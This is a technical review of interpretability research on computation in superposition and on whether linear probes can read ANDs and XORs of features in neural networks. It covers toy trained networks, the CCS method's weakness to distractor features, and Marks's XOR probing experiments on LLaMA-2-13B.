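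Even when a readout exists, a probe can fail for practical reasons. The theorem is about the outputs of the neurons, but most probes read the residual stream, which receives those outputs through a matrix that typically reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of four, so some readouts are lost. The probe must also learn the readout from examples, which may be rare. If two independent features are each on in 1% of texts, both are on in one text out of 10,000, so a random sample of a million texts contains only about a hundred positive examples of the AND. Researchers usually avoid this problem by building balanced datasets, which make rare combinations much easier for the probe to learn than they would be for the network during ordinary training.

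A counting argument also supports the inference. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that has to compute a given list of *m*′ ANDs. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to distinguish all possible lists, on the order of *m*′ log *m*′. A network of width *n* and fixed depth has on the order of $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, and the network can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The argument holds for any activation function, and also when the network is wrong on a fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit.

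This is compatible with universal-AND, where a layer whose width is a power of log *m* makes all $m^2/2$ ANDs readable. In universal-AND, the layer is the same whichever AND one wants, and the readout weights determine which pair is read. A network that needs particular ANDs for its next step has to store that choice in its own weights. Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction between representing outputs and computing the requested instance. When a researcher trains a probe, the labels therefore supply information that the network may never have had.

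A probe may be able to read far more functions than the network can compute for its own later use. With the unknown constants set to 1, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer can compute about ten million features for later use. If a million features are present, they have 500 billion pairwise ANDs. If all of these were readable, at most about one in 50,000 could feed a separate computation. A later layer might still depend on many of them at once through a sum, and the constants could change the figure substantially. Still, under heavy superposition, we should expect readable functions to go unused as the normal case, although the theorem proves only that this is possible.

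### Three or more features

The same methods extend to larger combinations. The random-subset layer for pairs already contains three-way ANDs. A probe can read one out by adding the averages for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) and subtracting the average over neurons that read all three features. If all three features are on, each pair average is close to 1 and the last average is close to 2, so the result is about 1. If only two are on, one pair average and the last average are both about 1 and cancel. *Computation in Superposition* gives this formula, and Hänni and colleagues give a more general construction, with a bias of −(*n* − 1), for ANDs of *n* features. Since any true-or-false function of *n* features is a weighted sum of such ANDs, every such function is linearly readable in principle.

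Errors grow quickly, however. The natural extension of XOR is parity, which is true when an odd number of the features are on. For three features it is

$$a + b + c - 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc,$$

where *ab* stands for *a* AND *b*. If every term has an error of up to ε, the total can be off by 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 times ε. For *n* features the multiplier is $(3^n - 1)/2$.

| Features | Largest total error | ε that guarantees correct classification |
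|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4ε | below 1/8 |
| 3 | 13ε | below 1/26 |
| 4 | 40ε | below 1/80 |
| 5 | 121ε | below 1/242 |

The total error grows by a factor of about √5 per feature if the errors are independent, rather than by 3 as in the worst case, where they all point the wrong way. If the errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$, each extra feature therefore multiplies the required width by about 5 when they are independent and by 9 in the worst case.

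Even that is optimistic, because larger ANDs are noisier to begin with. In the random-subset construction, a neuron is useful for a three-way AND only if it reads all three features, so *p* has to be larger, which increases interference. The error then shrinks only as $d^{-1/3}$, up to logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many neurons instead of four times as many. (This rate is slower than the one implied by the width Hänni and colleagues state.) In random layers, if one multiplies the signs of three weights instead of two, the contributions cancel on average even when all three features are on, unless the neurons have a nonzero bias.

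The argument that a probe can read almost anything is much stronger for functions of two features than for complicated functions. If a probe accurately read the parity of five unrelated features, it would be hard to dismiss that result as a by-product of one random-looking layer.

A network with several layers can do better if it corrects errors between them. Hänni and colleagues copy each feature onto a random set of neurons, then pass each neuron's total through a staircase-shaped function, built from ReLUs, that rounds any value within ⅓ of a small whole number to that number. Averaging over a feature's set of neurons then gives a more accurate reading than before. By alternating these layers with AND layers, a network of width *d* can carry out long computations on about $d^{1.5}$ features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this with the nearly $d^2$ features that Adler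 and Shavit reach by thresholding after every stage. Trained models may also correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite work finding that small changes to an activation in the language model GPT-2 small hardly alter its output, but they call this evidence weak.

### When a probe fails

Unlike the functions discussed so far, some are harder to read than one would expect, because storing features, reading them linearly and computing them require different numbers of neurons or dimensions. Adler and Shavit note that merely representing *m*′ features can take as few as order log *m*′ neurons, while computing them takes roughly $\sqrt{m'}$. Garg and colleagues found that linearly recovering every feature on every input with at most *k* features active requires nearly $k^2$ dimensions.

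Garg and colleagues prove that yes-or-no classification of every feature on every such input also needs nearly $k^2$ dimensions, even though a classifier only has to get on the right side of a threshold, not recover exact values. Adding a ReLU to the probe does not help, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings.

The proof arranges the interference in a square table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount by which feature *j* changes the reading of the probe for feature *i*. With *d* dimensions, the table has rank at most *d*. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. Applying this to every sufficiently large block of the table shows that some probe has at least 2*k* features that each change its reading by more than ε/*k*. At least *k* of them change it in the same direction, so an input with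 exactly these features on causes an error of more than ε in the reading.

Such an input may never occur in practice. On a typical input, some features push a reading up and others push it down, so their total effect is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of $k/\sqrt{d}$. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that with random storage directions, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *m* is enough to read all features correctly on any one given input with high probability. For a million features, an error of at most ½ and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the two papers show that the following numbers of dimensions are sufficient.

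| Features on at once | For one given input (Vompa) | For every input (Garg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 26,000 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 2.6 million |

A probe's score is an average over inputs, so Vompa's column is closer to what an experimenter would see, but its results depend on the feature directions being random. In a trained model, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions and often occur together, so their interference may not cancel.

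Linear probes have failed in practice to identify features that are present. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared them with a nonlinear method on activations whose true features were known. The nonlinear method searches for the sparsest combination of feature directions that would produce the activation. With 10,000 features, the probes scored below 0.1 out of 1 for how well they identified the features, even though they were trained on the true values. The nonlinear method scored at least 0.83 at every size tested and classified new combinations of features with at least 97% accuracy.

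However, the nonlinear method was given the true feature directions, which nobody has for a real language model. When the directions had to come from a sparse autoencoder, its advantage over ordinary probes disappeared. So a researcher whose linear probe fails currently has no reliable way to tell whether the feature is absent or just hard to read. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of step-by-step sparse decoding, so later layers of the network could in principle use a feature that no linear probe can read.

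## Small trained networks that compute in superposition

Hänni and colleagues proved that some layers, including ones with random weights, make the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. Their proof does not settle what training produces. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network small enough to examine in detail. It passes 100 true-or-false inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, through 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout is trained with the neurons to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. The inputs are not in superposition, since each has its own coordinate, but there is only about one neuron for every five ANDs. Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with neither, one or both inputs on counted equally, and added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

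### A circuit in which every neuron serves every pair

The network learned the task using neurons that each receive every input and contribute to every output. This differs from the sparse design that Hänni and colleagues used for their proof, in which each neuron receives a small random subset of the inputs. Each trained neuron has only two input weight values, one positive and one negative, which seem to be assigned to the inputs at random. Representative values are 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

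For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

- **A** has weight 0.1 on both inputs (56% of neurons).
- **B1** has 0.1 on the first and −0.25 on the second (19%).
- **B2** has −0.25 on the first and 0.1 on the second (19%).
- **C** has −0.25 on both (6%).

This example uses a bias of 0.05 and assumes for now that all other inputs are off. When both inputs are on, a B1 neuron receives 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

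| 1st input | 2nd input | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are AND and XOR. The network was trained only to compute AND, but the four classes respond differently enough that a weighted sum of them can produce any truth table for the two inputs. Class A alone could not do this, because it simply adds 0.1 to its output for each input that is on. The joint dependence on the two inputs comes entirely from neurons with a negative weight, which the ReLU can switch off.

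In the actual task, one to three other inputs are also on, and each shifts a neuron's total by 0.1 or −0.25, which is as large as the differences in the table. The readouts still work because these shifts affect all four classes alike and each readout averages over many neurons. With the weights above and exactly three inputs on in total, the AND readout averages 1.05 when both of its inputs are on and exactly zero otherwise. The XOR readout averages 1.31 when exactly one of them is on and zero otherwise.

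### Why a penalty on weights favours the plain feature

A probe can also read the first input alone from these neurons. The formula Newgas prints for this, 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C, reads the second input instead under the paper's own class definitions, since it gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 when only the second input is on. Swapping B1 and B2 corrects it, and the table below uses the corrected version. The table's last column gives the sum of the squared weights when each class's weight is spread evenly over its neurons in a layer of 1,000.

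| Readout | A | B1 | B2 | C | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st input | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 13.3 | 0.27 |
| AND | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 16 | 0.46 |
| XOR | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 26.7 | 3.3 |

Reading out the XOR requires about twelve times the total squared weight needed to read out the plain input, mainly because the XOR readout relies on the rare C neurons. Adding an unpenalized constant to the probe reduces the ratio to about 6.5. If the training data contain only cases where the second input is off, the first input and the XOR have identical labels, so both readouts fit perfectly. A probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights will then tend towards the plain input, although it may learn a blend of the two. Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute weights can reverse this tendency for some mixtures of the two weights.

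Large weights also pick up more noise. When both inputs of a pair are off and three other inputs are on, the typical error with these readouts is about 0.09 for the first input, 0.12 for the AND and 0.32 for the XOR. The XOR is there, but these readouts recover it least accurately. Scoring near 100% on the XOR would require a wider layer or a better readout than the one in the table.

### How much of this is training?

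When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. The learned circuit therefore shows that training can produce a layer of this kind, but not that training is necessary.

It is also not entirely clear why training prefers the dense circuit. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit's squared error grows as $s^2/d$, for *s* active inputs and *d* neurons. This beats the sparse design when *s* is small compared with $\sqrt{d}/\log^2 m$, where *m* is the number of inputs. The network above does not meet this condition, because the threshold is about 1.5 and *s* is 3. At this size, the formula for the sparse design also has each neuron reading 67% of the inputs, so the design is not really sparse. The other proposed explanation is that weight decay favors spreading a computation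 over many small weights, which seems more convincing for a network of 1,000 neurons.

The circuit also depends on sparse inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, and mainly in layers with no more neurons than inputs, training either left the first layer close to its initial values or produced outputs of roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. Thresholding those outputs at 0.6 gives a correct AND, but a probe for the XOR would stay at the 75% ceiling.

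All of this concerns inputs whose AND the network had to compute. Extending it to XORs of unrelated features, such as French text and dogs, takes a further step. In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas suggests that two separate sets of ANDs sharing a layer would merge into one dense circuit, because each set gains from averaging over all the neurons. A probe could then combine an input from one set with an input from the other. This is plausible, but testing it would require training a network on only some of the pairs, which Newgas had not done.

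### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues built a related model as a test case for interpretability tools, and it shows how easily something else can be mistaken for computation in superposition. The model has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each input *x* it has to output *x* + ReLU(*x*). A residual connection carries *x* to the output, so the 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions. Computing half of them perfectly and ignoring the others would give a mean squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06, so it seemed to be sharing neurons among functions.

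Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model stores its inputs along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so the copy that reaches the output contains a little of every other input. To correct for this, the neurons have to supply

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

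where *x* is now the whole list of inputs and the matrix *M* holds the unwanted overlaps. The second term is linear and nobody had intended it as part of the task. Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms and found that the advantage grew with the size of *M* and vanished without it. The neurons' directions lay mainly in the subspace of the 50 largest eigenvalues of *M*, which is what one would expect from a network that uses 50 neurons to undo as much of the mixing as it can. They also moved a trained network to data without the mixing term and continued training. The loss rose at once to the level of the naive solution or above.

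Their evidence against the original interpretation is strong, but it doesn't show that such a network can't compute in superposition. Follow-up work in 2026 found that a different loss probably makes it do so. The follow-up network has no residual connection and is trained on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Under squared error, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen, so ignoring half of the functions becomes worse than computing all of them with smaller errors. The network still learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50 when trained on squared error, but with every higher exponent tried, it learned all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were somewhat too small.

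Each input in the new network switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to about a dozen sets. When the experimenters moved one input's activity pattern onto another input's neurons, the output changed to that of the other input every time. This is good evidence that the sets identify the inputs and that the network uses these sets.

*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* reports a similar code on a task closer to language modelling. A small network is trained to spread probability evenly over a few chosen tokens from a large vocabulary, and it learns to give each token a sparse binary code. (A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. It can wrongly count an item as a member, but it never misses a real one.) The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct ones, as a language model's loss does, so a network can learn this kind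 of code without a fourth-power loss.

Circuits of this kind do not necessarily make XORs easy to read. In the 50-neuron network, a neuron's weight is about 0.34 for inputs whose set includes it and −0.02 for all others. If *a* and *b* can each be only 0 or 1, a neuron in *a*'s set but not *b*'s outputs 0.34 when only *a* is 1, 0.32 when both are 1, and zero when *a* is 0. A neuron in both sets adds the two inputs, which doesn't help a probe read the XOR. With these average weights, the outputs therefore depend jointly on *a* and *b* only through the 0.02 difference, compared with 0.10 in the B1 and B2 neurons of Newgas's circuit, whose ordinary outputs are smaller. A probe could amplify this difference, but it would amplify the noise as well. The readability of incidental functions can thus differ a good deal between networks that compute in superposition.

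Researchers can sometimes examine a network's circuit directly instead of using a probe. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) deciphers several small trained networks by looking for such codes in their weight matrices, without recording activations. The weights contain only the combinations that the network itself forms and uses, whereas a probe adds its own readout weights.

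### Do neurons in large models mix unrelated features?

Recent work on language models gives some reason to doubt that their neurons resemble those in Newgas's networks. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixing comes from neurons that start with one concept and expand to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he trained image models of different sizes, the smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated things together.

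He calls the estimates preliminary and says they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. That caveat matters more for probing than for his own argument. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

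These experiments measure which activations the model needs. A probe can use all of them, including weak ones that barely affect the output, which are a likely place for an incidental XOR. The findings therefore fit well with XORs that a probe can read but the model does not use. One could test this by setting the weak activations to zero and training the XOR probes on the rest.

Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once concerns what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas incidental functions depend on what makes neurons fire. For example, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron outputs a single concept but responds to two unrelated subjects. Unless its response to both together is exactly the sum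 of its separate responses, it carries information about their combination.

Even a neuron with a single subject is unlikely to be perfectly isolated. Features have to pass through a residual stream with few dimensions, which creates connections between them that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability. Linsefors, who doubts that neurons are in superposition, accepts that the stream is. A neuron for French that picks up a faint signal about dogs behaves like the neuron with weights 0.34 and −0.02, and leaves a trace of the combination proportional to its weight on dogs. Whether such traces add up to a readable XOR depends on how many neurons carry them and how noisy they are, and nobody seems to have measured this.

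The 2026 findings are evidence against one explanation of readable XORs, that language models pack unrelated concepts densely into the same neurons, as Newgas's network does. They are much weaker evidence against another explanation, that the XORs come from small leftovers spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons. In that case the XORs should be faint, and a probe would need large weights to read them.

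### Mixing without superposition

Incidental functions do not need superposition. Newgas also trained networks with as many neurons as input pairs, so they could have solved the task exactly by giving each AND its own neuron, but they still learned the dense circuit. These networks have far more neurons than inputs and no more required functions than neurons, so neither their storage nor their computation has to be in superposition, yet the same readout gives the XOR. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, for example because features lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

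A still smaller case comes from *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, which trains six neurons to recognise whether a first and a last name belong to the same famous athlete. Some of the neurons learned to share the athletes among them, as superposition would suggest. Others formed pairs that work by subtraction. Every first name gets a score and the matching last name gets the opposite score, so a correct name adds up to zero, and one of the two neurons fires whenever the sum is anything else. Two neurons like this can memorise any number of names. If the inputs are just *a*, with score 1, and *b*, with score −1, the pair outputs

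$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a) = |a - b|,$$

which is the XOR, from two neurons and two features. Conversely, superposition without any neurons that respond to both features together leaves the XOR at the 75% ceiling. Crowding makes such neurons harder to avoid, but a network with plenty of room can have them too.

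## Probing experiments on XORs in language models

The question of whether real language models make unrelated XORs readable arose almost by accident, during a dispute about a method for finding out what a model knows.

### Looking for truth without labels

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It trains a linear probe for truth without any labels. Each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, goes into the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe turns the two activations into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are the right answers. Training minimises the sum, over all questions, of

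$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is zero when either probability is 0, so it penalizes a probe that answers ½ to everything. The hope was that few features besides truth would fit this pattern.

A probe that only checks whether the text ends in "Yes" has zero CCS loss, so CCS first normalises the activations. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, does the same for "No", and rescales both groups to the same spread.

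Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the question can achieve as low a CCS loss as truth does. For any feature *h*, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can do this or that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. They gave movie reviews to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at predicting whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompts included a random opinion of each review from a character called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion.

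Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods with no consistency condition, also picked out the distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that all of these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem in terms of salience, which is how much the activations vary along a feature's direction. Normalisation removes the most salient difference, which is between the two answer words, and CCS then finds knowledge only if it is the next most salient difference.

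The probe receives one text at a time, so to output *h* for the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* for the "No" version, it has to compute the XOR of *h* and "the text ends in No". Probes for "Banana" and for truth both have to compute this XOR, the latter because "No" is right exactly when "Yes" is wrong. If the activation were just the sum of a part for the question and a part for the answer word, normalisation would leave both versions of a question with the same activation. Every probe would then give $p^+ = p^-$, and the loss could never fall below 0.2 per question. So CCS can work, for truth or for "Banana", only if the activations depend on the question and the answer word jointly.

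Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that a linear probe could do what the paper reported for "Banana" and "Shed". Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model makes the XOR linearly readable too. Shah suggested that this might be useful to later layers, because a linear readout of *a*, *b* and their XOR can produce any true-or-false function of *a* and *b*. Shah guessed that linearly readable XORs would be common, but didn't claim that they exist for arbitrary features. Marks thought even this guess was very unlikely to be right, partly because it seemed to imply that probes should fail on new kinds of data. In January 2024, Marks ran an experiment to refute it.

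### Marks's experiment

The data come from Marks's earlier work, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and consist of 1,500 statements that a city is in a given country and their 1,500 negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gives three basic features: whether the name is Alice, whether the statement contains "not", and whether it is true.

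| Statement (shortened) | Alice | "not" | True | Alice XOR "not" | "not" XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: Calgary is in Canada | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: Chicago is not in the United States | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: Oslo is not in Venezuela | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marks took activations from the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, at the period that ends each statement, then trained probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. Probes for the XORs reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

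The XOR in the last column of the table is the less surprising of the two. It records whether the city is in the country named, regardless of "not", and a model would have to compute this anyway to determine whether the statement is true. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning. Marks chose it because it is hard to think of any text that a model could predict better by using it.

A second version of the experiment makes the result more convincing. Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the plain statements, so that no linear probe could detect "not". If the activations had contained no joint information about the name and "not", a probe for their XOR could have used only the name and would have done no better than guessing. The probes for both XORs in the table still worked well.

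The result also held when Marks put the name at the end and took the activation there. It held for text generated by a LLaMA model and followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", with the XOR taken over those last two words.

PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed that the arbitrary XOR accounted for little of the variation. The first component separated statements with "not" from those without, and the third separated Alice from Bob. The XOR of these two features became visible only from about the sixth component on, where the two groups still overlapped.

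How well truth probes transferred depended on what changed between training and test. A probe trained only on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but one trained only on plain statements did much worse on negated ones.

Finally, Marks repeated the experiment on a copy of the model in which the entries of each weight matrix had been shuffled along its last dimension, erasing what the model had learned in training. Probes could still detect the name and "not", presumably because each word still had the same embedding every time it occurred. They could not detect truth, and the probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" did not exceed 75% accuracy.

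### How far to trust the numbers

Overfitting is a risk because Marks had only 2,400 training statements for activations with 5,120 dimensions, but it can't easily explain near-perfect accuracy on 600 held-out statements.

Some probes on the scrambled network scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Marks attributed this to the training and test sets not being independent. If statements about India are true half the time overall but more often in the training set, they must be false more often in the test set. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will then do worse than chance on those in the test set.

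A statement and its negation can cause the same problem if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. They share a city, a country and a name, but they have opposite truth values and opposite values for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A probe that memorises the cities will therefore tend to get the test statement wrong. This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect results on the trained model, but it does make the failure on the scrambled network less informative.

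Marks later ran a larger test with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% went away with more data. The test showed little about XOR because the probe for "true" did badly by itself. The test used the activation from the following word.

The 75% benchmark can also mislead, because logistic regression doesn't optimize for the boundary that achieves it. When all four cases are equally common, the XOR is uncorrelated with either feature, so the best fit puts no weight on either and the probe performs at chance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) demonstrates this with two synthetic features spread over 64 dimensions by a random linear map, where a linear probe scored 50.1%. A logistic probe that scores close to 75% on balanced data may therefore already be using some information about how the two features combine.

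In the one reported attempt to replicate the result on a different model, a commenter used an internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, again with "Alice" or "Bob" in front, and probed for the XOR of the name and the reviewer's sentiment. Probes for the basic features scored above 90%, while the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The commenter had low confidence in the result and presented it as trouble replicating, but it may be weakly positive. If a probe reads the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, the additive ceiling for their XOR is 70%, reached by always answering "true" for Alice, which is right half the time, and following the sentiment reading for Bob. At 95% sentiment accuracy, the ceiling would be 72.5%. One can't say more without the exact accuracies and the type of probe.

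XOR probes seem to do worse on small models. Another commenter reported that probes on Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000.

### Where the XOR could come from

Marks and the other participants proposed two main kinds of explanation for the XOR. Incidental explanations describe it as a by-product of high-dimensional geometry or of other computations, while utility explanations say that the model computes it because it helps.

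The simplest incidental explanation is chance. Each layer applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of features, and after a dozen layers some direction is likely to correlate with almost any function of two of them. This would happen even without training, so Marks tried the scrambled network.

Another possibility is that the model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, because the same parts of the network handle both. For example, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, dividing a fixed total of attention among them. Suppose a head at the final period gives equal weight to the name, to "not" and to everything else combined. The name gets half the attention in a plain statement and a third in a negated one. If the head writes +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, scaled by this share, then "not" weakens the signal for the name.

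The probe can get past 75% with two different heads, but not with one head like this, even if it can also read what that head writes about "not". If the second head gives the name and "not" each nine times as much weight as everything else combined, the name's share falls from 9/10 to 9/19 when "not" is present.

| Statement | Head 1 | Head 2 | 13.2 × head 2 − 21.75 × head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, without "not" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
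| Alice, with "not" | 0.33 | 0.47 | −1 |
| Bob, without "not" | −0.50 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Bob, with "not" | −0.33 | −0.47 | 1 |

The last column is positive exactly when the XOR is true. This works because "not" weakens the two signals in different proportions. The example also fits two of Marks's findings. Subtracting the mean of each group changes nothing, since Alice and Bob already cancel out within each group. The probe also needs large weights of opposite sign to amplify a small difference, so the XOR should be faint. Similar interference can occur when two features push the same neuron towards saturation. Newgas's small trained networks are an extreme case, in which a circuit for AND also makes XOR readable. Newgas offered them as an explanation of Marks's result.

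Marks favoured a third explanation, that the probe combines many features that are useful for the model to compute. If *a* is "the first name is Michael" and *b* is "the last name is Jordan", the model surely tracks their AND, and a probe can use that to build the XOR. Nobody would expect a dedicated feature for the combination of "Alice" and "not", but the model may have many features that correlate slightly with it, beyond their correlation with the name or "not" alone.

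Marks found it a little surprising that such weak signals could produce near-perfect probes. But many weak signals can add up to an accurate probe. If each feature shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, upwards when the XOR is true and downwards when it is false, and the noise in the features is independent, then the sum of 400 of them classifies about 98% of cases correctly. A model may not have 400 such features for an arbitrary pair, however.

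The utility explanation starts from Shah's remark that an XOR makes every other function of two features linearly readable. Marks objected that no later layer could use the XOR of "true" and "banana". The model would have to have learned to compute XORs in general, including many that it never needs. It would also have to stop somewhere, because 50 features have 1,225 pairs but about 10¹⁵ possible XORs of two or more features. Shah replied that XORs of many features are less useful than XORs of two, so the model would gain little by learning them. Shah also pointed out that a model might need XORs with "not" in particular to handle negation. Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis, and Shah expected both kinds of explanation to be partly right.

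A model can't make every XOR of the features it tracks linearly separable. Another commenter used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that making all XORs of *n* features linearly separable, including those of three or more features, requires at least $2^{n/2}$ activation dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so this is possible for at most 24 features. The limit is much looser for XORs of pairs alone.

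The explanations make different predictions, most of which nobody seems to have tested on a large model.

| Explanation | In an untrained network | Further predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | XOR is readable | XORs of more features are fainter |
| Shared parts | XOR is possible but depends on how the parts divide their work | Removing the heads or neurons that handle both features removes the XOR |
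| Correlated features | XOR is not readable | Accuracy varies from pair to pair, depending on which related features the model has |
| Usefulness | XOR is not readable | Removing the XOR harms later computation |

Low salience does little to distinguish these explanations, because all three incidental ones predict it and a model could also devote less capacity to an XOR that is only occasionally useful.

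The layer at which XORs appear would be more informative, but two versions of the utility explanation make opposite predictions about it. In one, early layers compute many combinations speculatively, before the model has computed which ones the prompt requires, and later layers discard most of them. XORs should be clearest in early layers, and training the model to be sparse or distilling it into a smaller one should make them fade. In the other version, the model gradually builds a general-purpose representation from which later layers can read many things in one step, so XOR probes should be less accurate in layers before 14. Marks's main experiment used only layer 14, so its results don't distinguish between the two.

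### Random layers and the scrambled network

Marks took the scrambled network's failure as evidence against the chance explanation. But according to a later theorem by Hänni and colleagues, a layer with random weights can be enough to make an XOR readable, so random weights alone don't explain why the scrambled network failed.

There is no strict contradiction, because the theorem holds only for sufficiently wide layers and sparse inputs. A small experiment by Fabien Roger, reported in reply to Marks, suggests that the number of separate features strongly affects whether XORs are readable. Roger passed vectors of random +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU blocks, each of which added its output to its input, as in a transformer. The XOR of two features was not readable when every coordinate was a separate feature, but it was readable when the input consisted of many copies of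 a shorter vector, so that each feature appeared in many coordinates.

This difference is expected if the error of a random layer is proportional to the number of features that vary at once. A thousand separate features fill 1,000 coordinates, as do ten features with a hundred copies each, but the error is a hundred times smaller with the ten copied features.

Marks's scrambled network was probably closer to the first case. The activation at the final period contains traces of the city, the country and every other word, and scrambled weights don't tend to favour the name or "not" over the rest. Training may create the redundancy that Roger had to put in by hand, because a model benefits from writing an important feature strongly and through many components. Roger thought features in transformers are often very redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough for XOR. On this view, chance mixing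 could still produce the XORs in the trained model, and the scrambled copy was a poor test because scrambling destroyed the redundancy.

Attention may also be part of the explanation. If scrambled heads spread their attention roughly evenly, "not" weakens the name's contribution by nearly the same proportion in every head, so the two-head method no longer works.

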